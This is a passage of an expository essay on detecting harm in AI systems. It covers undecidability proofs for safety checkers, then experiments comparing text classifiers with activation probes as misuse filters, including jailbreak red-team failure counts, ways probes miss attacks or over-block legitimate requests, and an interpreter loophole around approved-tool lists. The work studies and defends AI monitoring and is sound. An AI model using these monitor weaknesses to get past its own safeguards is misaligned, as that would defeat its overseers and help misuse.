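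The example also shows that harm is easier to confirm than safety. If a program will eventually perform the forbidden operation, anyone can confirm this by running it in isolation for long enough, but a program that has behaved well for a million steps may still misbehave on the next one. Pérez-Acle proves that a procedure can eventually identify every unsafe program, but that any procedure that eventually identifies every safe program will also label some unsafe ones as safe.

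Such difficult programs were rare in a random sample. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, and about 1.6 per cent of them performed the forbidden operation. A test that ran each program for eight steps missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, while a test of 128 steps missed none at any length. Random strings of instructions are not much like real software, though, and an attacker, or an AI system trying to get past a checker, would have a reason to write difficult programs.

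### Finite machines

Real computers have limited memory, so the halting problem is decidable for them in principle. A machine with *m* bits of memory has 2ᵐ states. If it receives no new input and hasn't stopped after 2ᵐ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, and it will repeat the same steps forever. A checker could therefore run the program for 2ᵐ steps and see whether it stops. But a controller with one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states, which is too many steps to run in practice.

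Time limits are more useful. A pump can only harm its patient while the patient is alive, so the checker can ignore anything after, say, 100 years. At a billion steps a second, the pump's program would run for about 3 × 10¹⁸ steps in that time. The checker can simulate all of them, so the question is decidable for any given series of sensor readings.

Pérez-Acle proves that, to be right about every program, a checker that reads code must sometimes take as long as running the program for the full time limit of *T* steps, up to a constant factor. For any *T*, one can write a short program that runs the checker on the program's own code, performs the forbidden operation if the verdict is "safe", and does nothing if the verdict is "unsafe". Any verdict that arrives well before the limit is therefore wrong.

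Franco and Gershenson reach a similar conclusion for AI agents that use a language model to choose which programs to run. When the agent's context, the values it handles and its running time are all limited, safety is decidable but PSPACE-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. This makes it at least as hard as applying Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm, which is DP-complete. The impossibility proof therefore doesn't apply to finite machines, but some programs remain far too hard to check. Like the original proof, these results are about the worst case.

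### Does it matter how the program works?

Fox disputes the claim that Rice's theorem makes containment undecidable. Fox calls any set of programs a trait. A trait is semantic if it depends only on which function a program computes, and syntactic otherwise. Fox proves that every non-trivial semantic trait is undecidable, but a syntactic trait may be decidable or undecidable.

Fox then argues that the traits we want in an AI system are probably syntactic. One program could write a secret into its memory, erase it, and then give a harmless answer. Another might compute the same answer without ever storing the secret, so only the second is properly contained. Fox also gives an example where speed matters, in which an autonomous bus carrying 20 schoolchildren has less than a second to choose between going over a cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car. A program that takes an hour to make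 the right choice is too slow to be a moral driver. Any trait that limits running time is syntactic, because every program has slower versions that compute the same function.

A syntactic trait can still be undecidable. Fox proves this for traits that consist of all the programs for certain functions plus a finite, non-zero number of other programs. If a checker could decide such a trait, it could also decide the semantic part by excluding the extra programs, which it could store in a list. Rice's theorem rules this out. Fox concludes that whether containment and morality are decidable remains open until someone defines them more precisely.

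Requiring programs to answer quickly doesn't make harm decidable, though Fox is right that Rice's theorem alone doesn't settle the matter. Suppose a program, given an input of length *n*, runs another program, T, for *n* steps, then gives a harmful answer if T has stopped and a harmless one if not. It always finishes promptly, and all its answers are harmless if and only if T never stops. So if inputs can be any length and the time limit leaves room for these steps, no algorithm can decide which programs are both prompt and harmless. Pérez-Acle uses a similar construction to show that no procedure can confirm every program that always answers its users.

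### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

No checker can be right about every program, and there are also limits on building one that matches the people who would otherwise do the checking. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving any problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

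In the version about harm, a program is harmful if it enters any state that someone has labelled harmful in advance. The checker must always finish and must not enter those states itself. The proof can then use a program that runs the checker on its own code, enters a harmful state if the checker returns "harmless", and otherwise stops. If the checker returned "harmless", it would be wrong, so an accurate checker never does. The program therefore always stops without doing harm. Anyone who trusts the checker can conclude from this that the program is harmless, but the checker can't return that verdict.

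Panigrahy and Sharan prove related limits for programs with a deadline and for checkers that give probabilities. In the second result, the probabilities a checker states need only be within 0.25 of the true ones. For any such checker that always finishes, there is a program that stops with a probability of at least 0.99, but the checker always abstains on it.

These theorems are correct, but they hold a checker to a very high standard. It falls short of human level if it fails on a single program that a person can solve, even one written specifically to defeat it. The person's advantage also comes from assuming that the checker is accurate, not from reasoning better. If that assumption is false, the person's conclusion may be too. Another AI system that made the same assumption could give the same proof, although someone could then write a program to defeat that system. Panigrahy and Sharan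 acknowledge that their results concern the worst case and that a checker could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

### What the replies cost

One way around these results is to accept only programs that come with a proof that they obey a stated rule. With proof-carrying code, the programmer supplies the proof and the computer checks it before running the program. The check always finishes, even if finding the proof took years. Engineers have proved that real software, including an operating-system kernel, obeys rules of this kind.

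A computer that requires a proof of safety rejects safe programs that come without one. Better proof methods would let it accept more of these programs, but never all of them. For any verifier that never accepts an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program of about the same length that it also never accepts. The program searches for a proof of its own safety that the verifier would accept, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. Such a proof would make the program unsafe, so the verifier accepts none, and the program searches forever without performing the operation. A proof also shows only that a program follows the rule someone chose, such as a maximum dose, which may still be too high for a particular patient.

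Another reply is to restrict the class of programs. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose building AI systems from components already proved safe, combining them only in ways that preserve safety, and forcing the systems to stop after a limited number of steps. If inputs have a fixed length of *L* bits, one can in principle check all 2ᴸ of them, though the number doubles with every extra bit. The length must be fixed because stopping every time is not enough, as the prompt program that runs T for *n* steps shows. Melo and colleagues also suggest checking each output as the system runs and replacing bad ones with a safe default. This requires a function that judges outputs correctly, which they assume is already available.

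Restrictions also exclude useful programs. Pérez-Acle took every possible machine of a few very small sizes and tested a rule that admits a machine only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it. The rule never admitted an unsafe machine, but the share of safe machines it admitted fell from 71.9 per cent with three states to 47.3 per cent with five. Alfonseca and colleagues reject restrictions for superintelligent machines because they think problems such as epidemics and climate change require unrestricted programs. Their argument gives a reason to expect restrictions to make machines less useful, but it doesn't prove that restricted machines would be useless.

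Restrictions can also fail because of loopholes. Franco and Gershenson point out that a list of approved tools achieves little if one of the tools is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. An agent can then run a dangerous program using only approved tools, by passing it to the interpreter as data.

The remaining reply is to let the checker answer "unknown". A checker can then always finish and never be wrong, but someone has to decide what to do with the programs it marks unknown. Running them all lets some harm through, while blocking them all also blocks some harmless programs. Amer and colleagues prove a similar result for filters on a language model's output. If the model can produce any text and the rule about forbidden text is undecidable, every filter that blocks all forbidden outputs also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

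A filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still make them rarely. Amer and colleagues also show that for any fixed pattern of use, some filter blocks every forbidden output and almost never blocks a permitted one, although no general method can construct such a filter for every undecidable rule. Pérez-Acle tested methods that could abstain on all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language. The methods classified 98.2 per cent of the programs as safe or unsafe and made no mistakes.

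Blocking can also do harm. Amer and colleagues warn that a filter may withhold a remedy or warning that someone needs. For example, an insulin pump that blocks every dose it can't prove safe will sometimes withhold one that would have saved the patient.

The harm a chatbot causes often depends on what a reader does with its text. Franco and Gershenson argue that it is impossible to verify whether a chatbot's output will lead a person to do something dangerous, because the person is like a computer running a program that the chatbot supplies. Amer and colleagues prove a similar result, but only for an idealised reader who carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They say it is "not a theorem about persuasion". Human readers forget, misunderstand and refuse, so the theorem gives no reason to think that detecting harmful text is either impossible or easy.

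## How do detectors that read text compare with those that read activations?

Only experiments can show how well a detector recognises harmful text. AI companies have run many such experiments, because they use these detectors to stop people from getting a model's help with weapons or cyberattacks. Some detectors are text classifiers, models that detect harm in the text going into or out of another model. Others are probes, small classifiers that read that model's activations. A probe is about as close as anyone has come to a working low-level predicate for harm, although, like the cat classifier, it detects something that people have defined in other terms.

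### How a text classifier works

The simplest text classifier is an ordinary language model whose prompt contains a policy (a written statement of what counts as harmful) and an instruction to score the text, say from 0 to 100. The system raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

A company can also train a model specially for the job. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is allowed and what is forbidden. A language model writes example conversations of both kinds, and engineers train another language model to tell them apart.

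Text classifiers compute their verdicts from their own activations. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built some of their text classifiers by replacing the part of a language model that picks the next word with a weighted sum of its activations, which gives a single score, and retraining the whole model. A probe also calculates a score from activations, but it takes them from the model it monitors, which stays unchanged.

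### How a probe works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, every layer of the network produces a list of activations, often thousands of numbers long. A linear probe turns such a list into a score between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · a + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation, and *b* is a constant. To compute *w* · *a*, multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. Suppose the two activations are 1.5 and 0.5, their weights are 2 and −1, and the constant is −1. The total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which σ turns into a score of about 0.82. An alarm with a threshold score of 0.9 goes off exactly when the total exceeds about 2.2. A linear probe with a threshold is therefore the simplest kind of predicate on activations.

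Scores for single tokens are erratic, so researchers smooth them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, averaged the totals over the latest 16 tokens during training. If one token has a total of 8 and the other 15 have −1, the average is about −0.4, so the single spike does not trigger the detector, but 16 tokens with a total of 3 each would. For the detector in use, the researchers switched to a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because the computer then has to store only one number between tokens.

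Training the probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange between a user and a model, while the probe must score every token. Suppose two conversations start with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful later. Ordinary training would push the scores for the shared paragraph towards 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues solved this by weighting each token's error in proportion to e to the power of its smoothed total. A token with a total of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with −3, so the harmless opening hardly affects the training. When they removed either the weighting or the smoothing, the probe missed more harmful exchanges.

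Researchers mostly choose which layers to read by trial. McKenzie and colleagues tried several layers of Llama-3.3-70B and chose layer 31 of 80. Cunningham and colleagues read every layer at once, and their probe did worse whenever they used fewer. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, such a probe has about 188,000 weights. The condition it tests is simple in form, but nobody could work out those weights by thinking about harm.

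### Where the labels come from

Text classifiers and probes are both trained by finding the weights that best reproduce a set of labels. People or models assign those labels by applying a policy written in ordinary words.

For a probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks, Kramár, Engels and colleagues had security experts choose and label short requests (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind, 2026). Cunningham and colleagues instead trained their probe to match the scores of a text classifier, which had learned from examples written to fit the constitution.

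McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect "high-stakes" interactions, in which a model's output could have serious consequences. This is broader than harm, since a sensible question about chest pain is high-stakes too. They had GPT-4o write the training examples and rate the stakes of each from 1 to 10. They discarded examples rated from 4 to 7 and those where GPT-4o's confidence in its rating was below 8 out of 10. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, and people who checked part of it largely agreed. The researchers call "high-stakes" a fuzzy and subjective concept and acknowledge that their probes may have learned only GPT-4o's interpretation of it.

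The most elaborate labels come from Reflection AI, which makes a language model called Beam. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) describes a probe that monitors Beam while it works as an agent, running commands and using tools. The records of these sessions are long, and they may include harmful requests that Beam refused. A single label for the whole session would not show which part was harmful, so the researchers labelled the parts separately.

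A language model first divided each session into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. For each chunk, a language model then worked through a fixed chart of questions from the company's cyber policy, considering the conversation up to that point. If the answer to a question was unclear, the model moved on to more specific questions or followed both branches of the chart. A chunk got a label only if all remaining branches led to the same verdict.

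The researchers left chunks unlabelled when the branches disagreed on them, because any label would have been a guess that training treated as fact. The probe still processed these chunks as context for later ones, but its scores on them did not count as right or wrong. The researchers also left them out of the test, so the results show only how well the probe detects clear cases, not how it handles the cases that the policy leaves open, which people would be most likely to argue about.

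Under the policy, writing a patch for a security flaw is always harmless and stealing passwords is always harmful, but scanning a network for weaknesses is harmful only if the aim is malicious. Although the probe reads only activations, it learned from labels that depend on people's aims.

### Judging a reply together with its prompt

"Double the dose tonight" may be sound advice or a deadly mistake, depending on the question it answers. A detector that reads only the reply can't distinguish the two cases, and a rule that reads only the insulin pump's controller has the same limitation.

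Anthropic's older system used one text classifier for the prompt and another for the reply alone. Cunningham and colleagues compared it with a single classifier that checks the prompt and then, as the model writes its reply, judges the prompt and reply together. They asked testers to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They counted a method as a serious failure of the system if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

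The older system had 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts, or 0.0187 per thousand. The new one had two in 226,000, or 0.0089 per thousand. The new system's rate was about half the older one's, but there were so few failures that, if the two systems were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the new system's favour about one time in four. The systems also protected different models.

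Later results make the improvement more believable. Anthropic tested two more systems that judge whole exchanges, and all three together had eight serious failures in about 993,000 attempts. By the same calculation, chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in twenty. The later systems also used newer classifiers, which may explain some of the improvement.

### Which kind makes fewer mistakes?

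Detectors should be compared at the same false-alarm rate, because any detector can catch every harmful case by flagging everything. Cunningham and colleagues set each of their detectors to flag 0.1 per cent of a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, then tested them on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to get information about weapons. The probe, which reads activations, missed about 1.4 per cent of the successful attempts. It did better than their smallest text classifier and almost as well as one three times that size, built from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions.

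McKenzie and colleagues also found that probes performed about as well as medium-sized text classifiers. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random high-stakes case higher than a random low-stakes one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Their probes averaged above 0.91 on six datasets that differed from the training examples, including medical notes and conversations about mental health.

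AUROC can hide weaknesses because it averages over all possible thresholds, while a company has to pick one. With the threshold set so that 1 per cent of low-stakes cases caused a false alarm, the best probe caught 43 per cent of high-stakes cases and the best text classifier caught 55 per cent. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither was good enough to block users on its own. The probe was also sensitive to particular words. It flagged a question about using an emergency exit to collect a food delivery, but not the same question without the word "emergency".

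*Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) tested a probe, a small neural network that reads only the final-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The paper reports F1, which combines the share of harmful cases a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 100. On one public set of examples, the probe scored 82.7, while published scores for text classifiers ranged from 71.8 to 89.9. On another, it scored 83.5, and the text classifiers scored between 76.8 and 81.9. A probe can therefore compete with models hundreds of times its size, but which kind of detector scores higher depends on the examples.

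### Reflection AI's result

Alfano and colleagues report the largest advantage for a probe. Their nonlinear probe contains a small recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the session and updates it at every token. The probe has about 350,000 adjustable numbers, and they trained it on more than a million labelled chunks.

Each detector used a threshold chosen to flag at most 5 per cent of the harmless sessions in a separate validation set. On new sessions, the probe detected 93.1 per cent of the harmful chunks, while the language model Kimi K3, reading the text, detected 72.7 per cent. The probe flagged 5.44 per cent of the harmless test sessions, slightly above the 5 per cent limit.

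The two detectors were prepared differently, however. Kimi K3 is a general-purpose model, and it scored each chunk in a single step from a prompt containing the policy. The probe had been trained on a million chunks labelled by the same procedure that produced the correct answers for the test. Alfano and colleagues point out that such a probe can beat a single-step text classifier without being better than the slower procedure behind its labels, which also read text. The experiment does not show how a text classifier trained on the same million chunks would have done. In Anthropic's study, where both kinds of detector had specialised training, the better text classifier stayed slightly ahead.

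On other data, the probe no longer had a clear lead. Alfano and colleagues tested 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless single requests, whereas the probe had been trained on long sessions. The probe had the highest AUROC, 0.962 against 0.948 for Kimi K3, but all three text monitors did better at false-alarm rates below 10 per cent. In 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe raised false alarms in about 18 and Kimi K3 in one. The probe had far more chances to raise a false alarm because it scored every token, while the text monitors judged each of these sessions as a whole.

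The researchers also trained similar probes with one label per session, which made them better at telling harmful sessions from harmless ones but worse at finding the harmful part. A company needs to know where the harm is if it wants to stop a model in the middle of a harmful action, but may not need to if it reviews whole accounts.

### Long inputs

Kramár and colleagues found that the simplest probes fail almost completely on very long inputs. Their linear probe averaged the scores of all the tokens in a prompt. If a prompt contains 900,000 tokens of harmless code that each score −1, and a harmful request of 100 tokens that each score 9, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request.

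A probe can use the highest running average in the prompt instead of the overall average, but a long prompt then has many more chances to produce a high value by accident. The probe the researchers selected calculates weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. The table compares it with two linear probes and with the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text with instructions to detect attacks.

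| Detector | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, overall average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading text | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

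All three probes were trained only on short prompts and short conversations, because training on long prompts cost 22 times as much. The selected probe did about as well overall as the language model, though the margins of error were wide. All the detectors missed some of the requests that people or models had designed to get past them, and Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

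The error rates also depend on a judgement about how much each kind of mistake matters. To choose a threshold, the researchers gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks, and 25 times the weight of false alarms on harmless questions about security. With other weights, the same probe would have flagged different prompts. The right weights can't be found in the activations, because they depend on how bad it is to turn away a programmer and how bad it is to help a criminal.

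### Using both together

Probes and text classifiers tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues ranked the exchanges in their test by each detector's score. The rankings from the probe and a text classifier were less similar than those from two text classifiers, although all three detectors were trained on the same kind of data. Averaging the scores of the probe and the better text classifier let through fewer harmful exchanges than using either alone. McKenzie and colleagues also found that combining a probe with a weaker text classifier worked better than the probe alone.

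Anthropic's final system uses this. A probe scores every exchange as the model writes its reply, and the system sends suspicious ones, about 5.5 per cent of the total, to a text classifier. For those, the final score is

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(text classifier)

where each *z* is a detector's total before σ turns it into a score between 0 and 1. The probe can afford to be oversensitive, because a false alarm at this stage costs some computing time and does not turn a user away.

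| Anthropic system | Serious failures per thousand attempts | Share of real queries refused | Computing cost (oldest system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifiers for prompt and reply | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One text classifier for the whole exchange | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier together | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

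The failure rate in the last row comes from one failure in 198,000 attempts, so it is very uncertain. The refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic in December 2025, when Anthropic ran the system in the background. It is much lower than the 0.38 per cent the company reported for its first Constitutional Classifiers.

A refusal rate of 0.05 per cent means 500 refusals in every million queries. If ten of the million queries are harmful and the system refuses all ten, the other 490 refusals are mistakes, even though the system correctly allowed more than 99.9 per cent of harmless queries. When harm is this rare, most alarms will be false unless the detector is extremely accurate.

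Kramár and colleagues combined the two kinds of detector in a similar way. Their system uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low, and sends the cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending 8 per cent of cases to Gemini gave a lower error rate than either detector alone, though the margins of error were again wide. Google has since added probes against cyberattacks to the public version of Gemini.

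### What the detectors cost

A probe takes little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations to answer the user. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small text classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. Kramár and colleagues put the ratio at more than 10,000, and McKenzie and colleagues put it at about a million. These estimates differ because the text models being compared were of different sizes.

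The savings in a working system are smaller, because the activations have to reach the probe and the user has to wait for its score. Alfano and colleagues measured this with 64 people using Beam at once. When the probe shared the model's processors, Beam produced 4.8 per cent less text, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When the probe had its own processor, Beam produced 0.6 per cent less text.

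*Undercurrent* (2026) describes software that runs probes inside the systems that serve language models to many users. A probe can stop a reply while the model is writing it, and if the probe takes too long, the operator decides whether the text goes through. The software comes without trained probes, so operators have to supply their own. It can check a condition on activations at every token without containing any information about harm.

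Probes also need replacing more often than text classifiers. A text classifier can guard a new model without retraining, because both old and new models write in words. A probe's weights refer to particular activations in one model, and the same positions in another model's list of activations generally represent something else. This is a small practical case of the ontological crises that threatened the diamond maximizer. Engineers solve it by running the labelled examples through the new model and training a new probe. They can reuse the labels because the labels describe conversations, not activations.

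### Misuse filters in late 2026

By late 2026, researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Reflection AI had all published designs for probes that detect misuse. The leading companies still had trouble deciding how much their filters should block.

In July 2026, for example, Anthropic brought back its model Claude Fable 5 with a new classifier. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocks a known way around the model's safeguards in over 99 per cent of cases. Montti (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* that it may also block more harmless requests. In August, Anthropic loosened a different set of filters. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the model's blocks on biology by about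 85 per cent to reduce false alarms. It kept them for fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons.

At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable) until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

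Whether a filter is good enough depends on what the model can do as well as on the filter's error rate. With the same weights and threshold, a filter that misses one harmful request in a hundred may be good enough for a model whose advice adds little to a textbook, but not for one that could guide a beginner through every step of an attack.

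## Do activation detectors recognise harm or its usual signs?

A detector can have a low error rate without recognising harm. Suppose every harmful request in its training data is about weapons and every harmless one is about cooking or homework. A detector that has learned only to recognise weapons will classify similar requests perfectly, but it will also block a museum curator who asks how to store antique rifles. If probes work this way, they detect something that often accompanies harm, and their test results are little evidence that a model's activations contain anything corresponding to harm itself.

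Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found probes that seemed to work this way. They trained probes on the last-layer activations of seven language models, using public collections of harmful and harmless requests. The probes were more than 98 per cent accurate on new requests from the same collections, but did far worse on harmful requests from other collections. The probe for Llama-3.1-70B fell from 99.4 per cent accuracy to catching about one harmful request in 200. Guessing would have caught half, so the probe had learned something that misled it on these requests. A plausible explanation is that it relied on grammar. The harmful requests in its training data were questions, while the harmless ones were mostly instructions. The harmful requests in the new collections were also mostly instructions.

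Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o make harmful requests harmless while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63 to 92 per cent of the harmless versions as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless requests in a different style, the probes classified 83 to 100 per cent of them correctly. Simple classifiers that used word counts instead of activations were usually over 95 per cent accurate on the original collections.

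This is strong evidence against probes trained on a few tidy collections of examples, but weaker evidence against the probes AI companies use, which are trained on much more varied examples. It also doesn't show whether a probe that ignores phrasing would respond to what the user requests or only to the topic.

### Requests on the same topic

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested this with pairs of requests on the same topic. The paper describes what a correct verdict depends on as

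H = h(T, I, C)

*H* is the verdict, harmful or harmless, under some policy. *T* is the text of the request, *I* is what the person intends, and *C* is the context, including the person's role, the target and whether the person has permission. Nobody can calculate *h*, and the equation only means that the verdict depends on all three. For example, one person may want to analyse a malicious program during an authorised investigation, and another may want to adapt the same program for an attack. Their requests can share most of the same technical vocabulary but should get opposite verdicts.

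A language model computes its activations from the text it receives, so a probe's score depends only on *T*. If an investigator and a criminal type the same words, a probe will give both the same score, just as no rule that read only the insulin pump's bits could separate its three deliveries. A user can claim in the prompt to have permission, but that claim can be false, as the pump's stored sensor readings can.

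Schwarz's experiment posed an easier problem, in which the request itself shows whether it is harmful. Language models drafted 450 pairs of requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled each pair. The two requests in a pair share a topic and have similar wording, but one asks for something harmful and the other for help with legitimate work. Schwarz used 70 pairs as the main set and the other 380 to check the results.

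For each of five language models, Schwarz built a probe from 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in public collections. The probe uses the direction from the average harmless activations to the average harmful ones:

v = (μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)) / ‖μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)‖

s(x) = v · z(x)

Each μ is an average over 100 requests, and dividing by the length of the difference gives *v* a length of one. The list *z*(*x*) contains each activation's highest value anywhere in request *x*. The score *s*(*x*) measures how far the request lies in the harmful direction. Schwarz set the threshold so that about 95 of another 100 harmful requests scored above it, then applied the probe unchanged to the matched pairs.

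| Model | AUROC, broad data | AUROC, 70 matched pairs | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 100% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 94% | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 94% | 69% |

The probes caught nearly all the harmful requests but also blocked most of the harmless ones. On Llama, the probe blocked 69 of 70 harmless requests.

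XSTest, a common test for false alarms, would not have revealed this. It is a public collection that includes 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Schwarz's probes blocked at most 1.2 per cent of them. Wang and colleagues' probes had flagged 40 to 80 per cent of the same prompts, but they used a different layer, type of classifier and method of setting the threshold. A probe's false-alarm rate on XSTest therefore depends heavily on its design, and a low rate does not guarantee few false alarms for people whose legitimate work involves dangerous subjects.

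The probes did pick up some of the difference within the pairs, scoring the harmful request higher than its harmless partner in 83 to 93 per cent of the 70 pairs. But a filter has to apply one threshold to all requests. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests in one pair score 12 and 10, and those in another pair score 9 and 7. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but any threshold low enough to block the harmful 9 also blocks the harmless 10.

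Choosing a better threshold helped only partly. Schwarz set the threshold using some of the matched pairs and tested it on the rest. The average of the error rates for harmful and harmless requests was still 23 to 33 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. More flexible classifiers trained on the same broad data made the opposite mistake. They missed 33 to 80 per cent of the harmful requests, while blocking at most 21 per cent of the harmless ones.

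### What better labels can restore

The activations did contain the missing distinction. For three of the models, Schwarz trained new probes on some of the matched pairs and tested them on others, and the probes' AUROC was between 0.980 and 0.995. A probe learns whatever separates its two groups of training examples. Topic is enough to separate examples about bombs from examples about birthday cakes, but when both groups are about the same malicious programs, the probe has to use some other difference.

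The experiment doesn't establish that the retrained probes recognise what a request asks for, because they may have relied on its wording. A classifier that counted only single words and two-word sequences reached 0.955 when trained on the same pairs, and Schwarz found no measurable advantage for activations over text-only classifiers on the main set. The requests must still have contained verbal clues. For example, if the harmless ones used words such as "analyse" more often, counting words could separate many of them from the harmful ones.

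Activations had a clearer advantage over words when the classifiers were trained only on the broad data. On the matched pairs, the word-based classifiers' AUROC fell to between 0.535 and 0.567, barely better than guessing, while the original probes kept an AUROC of at least 0.701. The probes had learned something beyond vocabulary that transferred to the matched pairs, but they were not accurate enough to use as a filter.

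Schwarz also tried probes built from 4,082 other requests, which a person had sorted into 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories. With thresholds set on that collection, the best of these methods caught 87 to 97 per cent of the harmful requests in the main set and blocked 13 to 26 per cent of the harmless ones. On the other sets, they blocked no more than 14 per cent of harmless requests but sometimes caught only 56 per cent of harmful ones. More varied examples may explain the improvement, but the method and the prompt format changed at the same time.

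The study has several limits. Its pairs are synthetic, so the blocking rates are not forecasts for real users. The models have 7 to 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, and other people had altered two of them to refuse less. Schwarz alone assigned the labels. A language model agreed with 94 per cent of them when it judged each request separately, but it judged only 72 per cent of the pairs to be framed alike. Because the requests had no sender whose authorisation anyone could verify, the labels describe only what each request asks for. A working filter would have the same problem.

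### Carrying a probe to a new model

If a probe had found harm itself, one might expect it to work in more than one model. A probe's weights are generally useless in an unrelated model, but they can work in a related one. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models, which are language models before their developers turn them into chatbots. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two models built from its base model. These were the developer's chat model and a distilled model, which had learned from reasoning written by a stronger model.

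Tsatsos measured the direction from the average activation on safe prompts to the average on unsafe ones in each model, and found that it had rotated considerably in the successors, by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet the probes' AUROC changed only slightly on XSTest, which was also used to train them, by between −0.011 and +0.027. On the separate OR-Bench prompts, it changed by between −0.015 and +0.053.

Geometry explains part of this. If a direction rotates by an angle θ and nothing else changes, the old probe keeps cos θ of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts, which is 87 per cent at 30 degrees. The probes on the distilled models kept between 88 and 98 per cent, more than their angles predicted, possibly because a linear probe responds only to movement along its own weights. The activations can shift in thousands of other directions without affecting the score. Directions unrelated to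 safety, such as the one from short prompts to long ones, rotated by similar amounts, so distillation did not seem to disturb the safety direction in particular.

Tsatsos also compared the probes with classifiers given only the text. XSTest is hard for these classifiers because its unsafe prompts reuse the alarming words of its safe ones. For example, "How can I kill a person?" is the counterpart of the question about the Python process. The probes on the base models scored between 0.878 and 0.931, and the best text-only classifier scored 0.728. The probes' lead was smaller on OR-Bench, at 0.03 to 0.20. They scored between 0.669 and 0.840 there, and the text-only classifier scored 0.640.

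OR-Bench includes prompts that sound harmful but were classified as harmless by its moderation system. At their default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of these, compared with 59 to 81 per cent of the toxic prompts and at most 3 per cent of ordinary instructions. In the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38 to 68 per cent of the harmless but alarming prompts. Thresholds also transferred badly between collections. A threshold that flagged 90 per cent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest flagged only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

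Transfer shows that a base model and its successors share a feature the probe can use. It is weak evidence that the feature is harm, since a detector of alarming topics could transfer just as well, along with its false alarms. Tsatsos's evidence is also limited to the Qwen and Llama families and one distillation method.

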